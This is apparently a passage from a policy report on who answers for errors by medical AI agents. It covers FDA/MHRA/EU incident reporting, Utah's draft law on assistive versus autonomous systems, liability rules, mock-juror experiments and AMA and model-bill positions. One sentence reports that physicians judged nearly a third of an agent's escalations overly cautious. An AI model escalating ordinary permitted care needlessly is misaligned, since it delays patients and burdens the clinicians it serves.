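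The AI Act's high-risk duties don't yet apply to the agent. The EU's 2026 amendment postponed their start for medical devices from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. For high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as emergency triage, the new date is December 2, 2027. An agent on the market before the relevant date generally comes under the duties only if its design later changes significantly, and a new language model might count as such a change. The European Commission has also proposed that the high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to medical devices, and that AI in those devices be regulated mainly through device law. Until lawmakers adopt that proposal, the maker has to plan for both laws.

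### Reporting harm

Suppose the agent doubles the woman's lisinopril even though her last potassium result was high, and ten days later she arrives at a hospital with a dangerous heart rhythm. If the agent is a device, the following binding duties apply:

| Place | Who reports, and to whom | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The maker, to the FDA | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed to protect the public |
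| United States | The hospital, to the maker, and also to the FDA after a death | Deaths and serious injuries | 10 working days |
| United Kingdom | The maker, to the MHRA | Serious incidents | 15 days, 10 for a death or unexpected serious deterioration, 2 for a serious public health threat |
| European Union | The maker, to the national device authority | Serious incidents | The same as in the United Kingdom |

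The AI Act has its own reporting duty, but for medical devices that duty will cover only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already covers injuries.

US reporting duties have large gaps. If the agent is an A1 product outside device law, nobody has to tell the FDA about the woman's injury. The hospital rule doesn't cover doctors' private offices, so they have no duty to report even when the product is a device. A hospital must report an injury only if it has information suggesting that the device may have contributed. At A2, the record shows an order that a doctor approved, so staff may attribute the injury to a prescribing error and never mention the agent.

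Joyce and colleagues describe the same problem more generally in a white paper based on a September 2025 workshop and interviews with health systems, companies and regulators. Patients and families are often the first to notice harm, but they usually can't see that AI played a part in their care. Staff may not know either, and frequent software updates can change the risks without anyone realising. No set of procedures for keeping patients safe from AI errors is widely used, and it is often unclear whether the hospital or the vendor is responsible. The paper is expert opinion and doesn't estimate how many events hospitals miss.

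The Joint Commission and CHAI guidance provides for voluntary reporting of safety events, which include unsafe recommendations, declining performance and near misses. Near misses are especially useful because they can expose a fault before it injures anyone. If a pharmacist had noticed the woman's potassium result and stopped the order, the hospital could have checked every other dose the agent had raised that week.

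Duke Health has added an AI flag to its ordinary form for reporting safety events. When someone ticks it, a clinical reviewer, a monitor from the AI governance team and the people responsible for the tool join the investigation. They record the cause, severity and remedy, and a dashboard tracks events by tool and location. The design is sensible because staff don't have to learn a second reporting system. But someone who works in Duke Health's AI governance programme co-wrote the white paper, which doesn't report how many events the flag has caught. Events will also go unflagged if the person filling in the form doesn't know that an agent was involved.

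Joyce and colleagues want hospitals to share what they learn, and suggest legal protections for those that report AI errors. They point to a registry run by the American College of Radiology, which automatically collects results from AI tools and can reveal trends sooner than any one hospital could detect them. Public access to information about AI tools is a separate problem. In Medicare's WISeR pilot, which uses AI to review requests for coverage, the government sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors in the first three months without announcing it. Nonalgorithmic reports that the records came out only through a lawsuit. According to those records, the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas and human review raised the figure to 84%, so reviewers approved more than half of the requests the AI hadn't.

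A hospital using the lisinopril agent could do something similar before anyone suspects the agent of causing harm. The audit log identifies every order the agent prepared or sent. Each week, staff could search those patients' records for high potassium results, kidney injury or emergency visits in the month after a dose change, then compare how often these occurred with the rate among patients whose doctors changed the dose without the agent.

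## Who answers for an error: Utah's draft law and the liability question

If such a search found an injured patient, device law might require someone to report the injury, but it wouldn't determine who should compensate her. In the United States, that is mostly a matter of state law. A patient who sues for malpractice has to show that her care fell below the standard of a reasonable clinician and that this caused her injury. She may also be able to sue the maker of a defective product. Courts developed both kinds of claim long before software could prepare or send a prescription.

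For now, care providers usually bear the cost of an error. "Right now it's the health system," Brian Anderson, the head of CHAI, says in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026). He describes a "standoff" between hospitals and the leading AI companies over who will control agents and answer for them.

Utah may settle the liability question by statute. On November 24, 2026, its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, working with state representative Dave Shallenberger, posted a draft law called "Clinical Artificial Intelligence Governance" for the legislature's 2027 session. The Office calls the text "not set in stone" and has asked for comments. This section's account of the draft's provisions follows a summary that the commentary site Nonalgorithmic published a week later.

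### Three classes of system

The draft classifies a system by what it does before a clinician decides. The renewals in the table are illustrations.

| Class | What the system does | A lisinopril renewal in this class |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Drafts notes or suggests a diagnosis, but takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides | The agent prepares the renewal and a physician approves it |
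| Directive | Takes a clinical action before a provider reviews it, under an approved written protocol | The agent sends the renewal if the dose is unchanged and a recent potassium test was normal |
| Integrated autonomous | Diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review | The agent decides for itself whether the drug is still suitable, and sends the order |

Assistive systems correspond to levels A0 to A2, and directive and autonomous systems to A3 and A4. Under the draft law, a company could run a directive or autonomous system in Utah only under a regulatory mitigation agreement like Doctronic's, and no agreement could waive malpractice liability.

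The draft doesn't clearly separate the upper two classes. It doesn't count a review as meaningful if it comes after the output has reached the patient, so most directive systems also act without meaningful review. The difference seems to be the written protocol. The overlap matters little for now, because both classes need the same kind of agreement.

### What counts as meaningful review

Much more depends on the line between assistive systems and the rest. For a review to be meaningful, a licensed provider must evaluate the output for that particular patient before it reaches her, and must have the authority to change or reject it. The draft lists five practices that don't count:

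- checking only a sample of the outputs
- waiting to check an output until the patient has already received it
- making sure that the software worked or the paperwork is filled in, and nothing more
- letting the output go ahead unless a clinician stops it
- giving the review to a clinician who lacks the time or information to judge each output properly, or who has too many to get through

Several arrangements described in earlier sections would fail this test. Doctronic's second phase relies on checks after the order has gone out, and its third phase relies on checking samples. In the Boston study of AMIE, a physician watched each chat and could stop it, which is the fourth practice on the list. The g-AMIE design, which withholds all advice until a physician approves it, would probably pass.

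The draft law is harder to apply to agents that telephone patients. Hippocratic AI's agents, for example, give patients advice but don't diagnose or prescribe. If Utah counts that advice as a clinical action, a hospital there would need a state contract for calls that hospitals elsewhere already make routinely. The legislature should settle this before it passes the law.

The fifth exclusion is the most important because it covers reviews done in name only. It is also the hardest to apply, since it sets no maximum workload. A physician who spends 20 seconds on each renewal can approve 180 an hour, while one who spends three minutes can approve 20. The audit log would show how long each review took, but a jury would still have to decide whether 20 seconds was enough for a particular patient.

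On a natural reading of the draft law, a hospital could also move a system into a stricter class without changing the software. If it halved the number of reviewing physicians, the rest might no longer have time for meaningful review, in which case the assistive system would have become one that prescribes without such review. The hospital would then be operating the system without the required agreement. This gives the hospital a financial reason to protect review time, which an instruction to "verify all answers" does not. However, the hospital might not learn that the system had changed class until a patient sued.

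### Six questions for every tool

The draft would require a hospital to answer six questions in writing about each AI tool it runs. A hospital that used an agent to prepare lisinopril renewals might answer as follows:

| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Which version is running? | The version of the model and of its instructions, recorded with every order |
| Which of the three classes is it in? | Assistive |
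| Which patients does the hospital use it on? | Adults on a stable dose with a potassium test in the past year |
| Who may act on its output, and when must a clinician review or overrule it? | A physician, before every order |
| Who learns of a failure? | The patient's doctor, the hospital's safety team and the vendor |
| Who answers the lawyer's letter? | A named hospital lawyer, with the vendor's duties set out in the contract |

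Utah would enforce these duties through the hospital's license, so they would have more force than the Joint Commission's voluntary guidance. The first question can be hard to answer because a vendor may replace a rented model without telling the hospital. Stanford could answer it from its gateway logs, but a small clinic might have to ask the vendor.

None of the six questions covers how often the tool is wrong. The draft partly makes up for this by requiring hospitals, before they deploy a predictive tool, to find out how it was built and how well it performs. HTI-5 will no longer require software makers to disclose much of this information.

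Under the draft law, hospitals also couldn't require employees to use a tool as a condition of employment. Penda's coaching and rankings might still be lawful in Utah, but a hospital couldn't dismiss a doctor for declining to use the software.

### The liability rules

Under the draft, neither using AI nor declining to use it breaches the standard of care by itself. If a clinician relies on a wrong output, her care is presumed adequate as long as nothing the system displayed should have alerted her to the error. The patient can rebut this presumption by showing that a reasonable provider would have caught the mistake. The presumption protects only the clinician. The hospital and the developer can still be liable, including for how they chose, configured, deployed and monitored the system.

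The draft law sets stricter rules for systems that act before a clinician reviews the output. It treats whoever controls such a system as a health care provider, whom a patient can sue for malpractice. Controllers include the developer and anyone with the power, formally or in practice, to deploy, configure, direct, limit or switch off the system. The patient can recover the full amount from any one of them.

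Full recovery would change Utah's normal rule, under which each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault. Suppose a patient has $600,000 in medical costs and lost earnings, and a jury puts 70% of the fault on a start-up and 30% on a hospital. If the start-up is bankrupt, the patient would normally collect only the hospital's share, $180,000. Under the draft, she could collect all $600,000 from the hospital if it counted as a controller. The hospital would then have to try to recover the start-up's share itself.

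Developers may benefit from being treated as providers. Utah caps damages for pain and suffering in malpractice cases at $450,000, and that cap might apply to a company with provider status.

### One wrong renewal under two arrangements

Suppose the woman who takes lisinopril asks an agent like Doctronic's for a renewal. She says her last blood test was fine, but a test ten days ago showed high potassium, and she hasn't heard her clinic's voicemail telling her to stop the drug. The agent can't see her clinic record and recommends a 90-day supply. Two weeks later she is in hospital with a dangerous heart rhythm.

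In the first version, a physician reviews and approves the recommendation. The system is assistive, and the case against the physician depends on what the screen showed her. If it showed only a stable dose and a patient who reported normal tests, the presumption probably protects her. The patient's lawyer could still argue that a reasonable physician would have asked for the actual result before approving a 90-day supply. If the screen also showed that the patient had recently started spironolactone, which can raise potassium too, the physician had a warning and the presumption would probably fail.

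An awkward side effect of this rule is that a clinician is safer from a lawsuit when the system displays less, because she can reasonably detect fewer errors. The fifth exclusion works in the opposite direction, because a clinician with too little information to judge an output hasn't meaningfully reviewed it. The patient's lawyer could therefore argue that a sparse screen takes the whole system out of the assistive class and makes its controllers liable as providers. Whether that argument would succeed is probably the most important open question about how the two parts of the draft interact.

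In the second version, the agent sends the renewal and a physician checks it three days later. The patient can now sue the company as a health care provider, and she doesn't have to prove that any individual doctor was careless in approving the order. Under Utah's current pilots, she could also sue a doctor. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, every prescription goes out under the license of a named physician, who either approves it or sets the protocol that the agent follows. The patient could claim that the physician was negligent in setting a protocol that let the agent rely on her word about a blood test.

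| Possible defendant | A physician approved the renewal first | The agent sent it first |
|---|---|---|
| The physician | Yes, but the law presumes she met the standard unless the error was reasonably detectable | Yes, for a careless protocol or poor supervision |
| The company that built and runs the agent | Yes, with no presumption in its favour | Yes, as a provider, for the full amount |
| A hospital that offers the agent to its patients | Yes, for choosing, configuring or monitoring it badly | Probably, for the full amount if it can configure the agent or switch it off |
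| The supplier of the underlying language model | Perhaps, under ordinary product or negligence law | Perhaps, for the full amount if its ability to cut off the model counts as control |

The last row could matter a great deal to companies such as OpenAI. A supplier that rents out a general-purpose model can usually disable a customer's access, which would fit a literal reading of the definition. But the supplier may know nothing about the lisinopril protocol, and a court might decide that disabling access to the model isn't the same as controlling the agent.

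The second version is still hypothetical for Doctronic. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that a practitioner was authorizing every request in early November.

### How mock jurors judged radiologists

The draft leaves juries to decide what a reasonable provider would have noticed. Two experiments by Bernstein and colleagues, summarised by Nonalgorithmic, suggest how jurors might respond when a doctor disagrees with AI.

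In the first, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, 652 adults read a malpractice case about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. The facts about the AI differed between versions of the case:

| What participants read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| The case involved no AI | 56.3% |
| An AI had flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| An AI had flagged the bleed, but half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% |

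The radiologist made the same mistake each time, but he lost the support of about one participant in six when he overrode a correct AI. Telling participants about the false alarms more than reversed the effect. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *Trump admin unveils Medicare Advantage overhaul*, suggest that people tend to assume medical AI is never wrong, and the third result is consistent with that.

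Differences of this size could decide trials. A civil jury in Utah normally has eight members, and six must agree on a verdict. If each juror formed a first opinion independently at these rates, at least six would favour the patient in 24% of juries with no AI in the case, 63% with the AI's flag, and 13% with the flag and its false-alarm rate. These percentages aren't forecasts, because real jurors hear days of expert testimony and persuade one another, but they show how a moderate shift in individual opinion can become a large shift in verdicts.

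In the second experiment, published in *Nature Health* in 2026, about 75% of participants sided against a radiologist who read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. The experiment measured how jurors judge the two procedures and did not test whether a second reading catches more bleeds.

Some of this probably applies to language-model agents too. A physician who overrode an escalation by Doctronic's agent and injured a patient would be in much the same position as the radiologist who dismissed a flag. Her lawyer would want the jury to know that physicians had considered nearly a third of the agent's escalations overly cautious.

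The comparison is weaker for the lisinopril case, because the physician there accepted a wrong recommendation, while these radiologists rejected a correct one. An expert can also still examine a scan in court, whereas a dispute about an agent may depend on a question it never asked. We can't tell from these results whether jurors would forgive a doctor for relying on a persuasive recommendation or blame her for not thinking for herself.

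The experiments expose a gap in Utah's draft. The presumption protects a clinician who follows a wrong output, but apparently not one who rejects a correct one. If jurors also punish doctors for overriding AI, the statute and the jury would both push doctors to accept whatever the system recommends, as automation bias already does. The legislature could reduce the problem by also protecting clinicians who record their reason at the time they override an output.

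### The American Medical Association's position

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, argues that whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm should be accountable. In late October 2026 it published a liability framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets indemnification clauses. These clauses make one party to a contract cover the other's losses, so a vendor can use them to pass the cost of its own errors to a hospital or practice.

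The concern about these indemnification clauses is well founded. Letting an injured patient recover full damages from any controller helps the patient, but contracts between the controllers may determine who finally pays. If a hospital has agreed to cover the vendor's losses, it can end up paying for a verdict against the vendor. A law meant to make developers more careful would then have little effect on them. Utah could prevent this by refusing to enforce indemnification for harm caused by a vendor's own negligence.

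In an issue brief, the AMA assigns distinct responsibilities to physicians, developers and health care organisations, and says that protecting patients requires each to answer for its part (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). In November the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when AI products injure patients (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *Docs want legal shield from AI errors*). Such laws would directly benefit the AMA's members.

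The AMA's general principle is sensible but doesn't always identify one party. In the lisinopril case, the developer could have made the agent require a test result, the hospital could have connected it to the clinic's records, and the physician could have asked for the result. Any of these steps might have prevented the harm, probably at different cost. Broad protection from liability would also give physicians less reason to review carefully. Utah's presumption is a better compromise because it no longer applies when the clinician had a fair chance to notice the error.

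### Bills that would license AI services

Other proposals would license companies to provide care through AI. The *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) is a model bill for states to copy, from the Cicero Institute, a think tank founded by the venture capitalist Joe Lonsdale. It would create a license for an "AI Augmented & Autonomous Service Provider" and set rules on liability, billing and insurance. The institute's memo for the bill, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), presents licensing as an alternative to the bans and heavy restrictions it attributes to states such as California and Illinois.

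The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings state legislators and businesses together to write model laws, has posted a draft *Clinical AI Services Act*. The act would create the same type of provider, along with an advisory board and a regulatory sandbox. The draft becomes official ALEC policy only if the council's members and board approve it. A bill written for the Iowa Legislature uses the same license.

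Licensing would have advantages over Utah's temporary contracts. Patients would know in advance which company is responsible for their care, and the state could require that company to carry insurance. The state could also suspend a licensed company before anyone was hurt, whereas a malpractice case can begin only after an injury. Utah's draft would make controllers answer in court as providers without licensing them to practise.

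One provision of the Cicero bill would weaken that supervision by requiring a super-majority vote for any rule that restricts what AI may do. The institute says this will keep professional "turf wars" from deciding the outcome. Doctors do have an economic interest in limiting competition, but the requirement would also stop a bare majority of regulators from restricting AI in response to new evidence of harm. A stated aim of the bill is to give investors certainty, and this provision seems to put that aim ahead of patients' safety.

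The Iowa bill separates licensed clinical services from "advisory AI", whose user, who can be a patient or a clinician, "is expected to" review each suggestion and decide how to act on it. That expectation is much easier to satisfy than Utah's test of whether the reviewer had the time and information to do the review. A company could keep its AI in the advisory category by telling busy doctors to check everything, even if few of them did.

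Tanner reports that state legislatures considered more than 280 health care AI bills in the first half of 2026, and 33 had become law in 22 states by the end of July. A company selling one agent nationally may therefore face different rules in different states about who is responsible for it.

Federal proposals mostly concern developers. The AI LEAD Act, a bill from Senators Durbin and Hawley, would let people sue AI developers under federal law over defective designs, missing warnings and broken warranties, according to Baker Donelson's *AI governance in health care*. A separate discussion draft from March 2026 would also treat an organisation that substantially modifies an AI system as a developer. A hospital that retrains a model on its own notes could then be liable both as a care provider and as a developer.

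### Clinicians, hospitals or developers

The case for holding clinicians liable is that they know the patient and can stop a wrong order. Courts, insurers and patients already understand how malpractice works, and a doctor who can be sued has a reason to read what she approves. But the threat of a lawsuit doesn't give her more time or better information. The physicians who missed planted errors in drafted messages probably didn't lack motivation. Heavy liability could also lead cautious doctors to refuse tools that would help their patients.

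Hospitals control more of the conditions for safe use. They choose the agent, decide which records it can read and set how many cases each reviewer must handle. They can also search for injuries across thousands of patients, which no single doctor can do. But a hospital can't inspect or repair a rented model, and a small clinic has little power to negotiate with the company that supplies it. If hospitals had to pay for every error, small ones might have to give up agents, including some that are safer than current practice.

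A developer can fix a fault for all patients at once. Suppose an agent makes one serious error in 10,000 renewals. A clinic that handles 2,000 renewals a year would expect one such error every five years, too few to reveal a pattern, while a developer with 500 such clinics would expect about 100 a year. Making the developer pay for these errors gives it a strong reason to look for the cause. The objection is that a developer can't foresee every local failure, such as a laboratory feed that stops working, and may raise its prices or leave health care if it has to insure against all of them. Small companies may also be unable to pay, a problem that Utah's insurance requirement for its pilots is meant to address.

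Because developers' liability rises sharply when no physician reviews the agent's decisions, they also have a reason to keep a physician in name only. A developer could pay a doctor to approve hundreds of renewals an hour and call the agent assistive. The draft's five exclusions are meant to stop developers from evading its division of liability this way, which would otherwise be easy.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in *Policy Work* that it wants responsibility to fall on whoever made the real decision "rather than on whoever is easiest to name". That is a better principle than assigning every error to one profession or industry. The draft applies it well to systems that act first, because the people who configured the agent made the decision that mattered. For an assistive system, the result depends on evidence about the particular review: what was on the screen,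 how long the physician looked at it and how many other cases were waiting. The hospital and the vendor hold that evidence, so the law would work better if it also required them to keep the audit log and give it to an injured patient.
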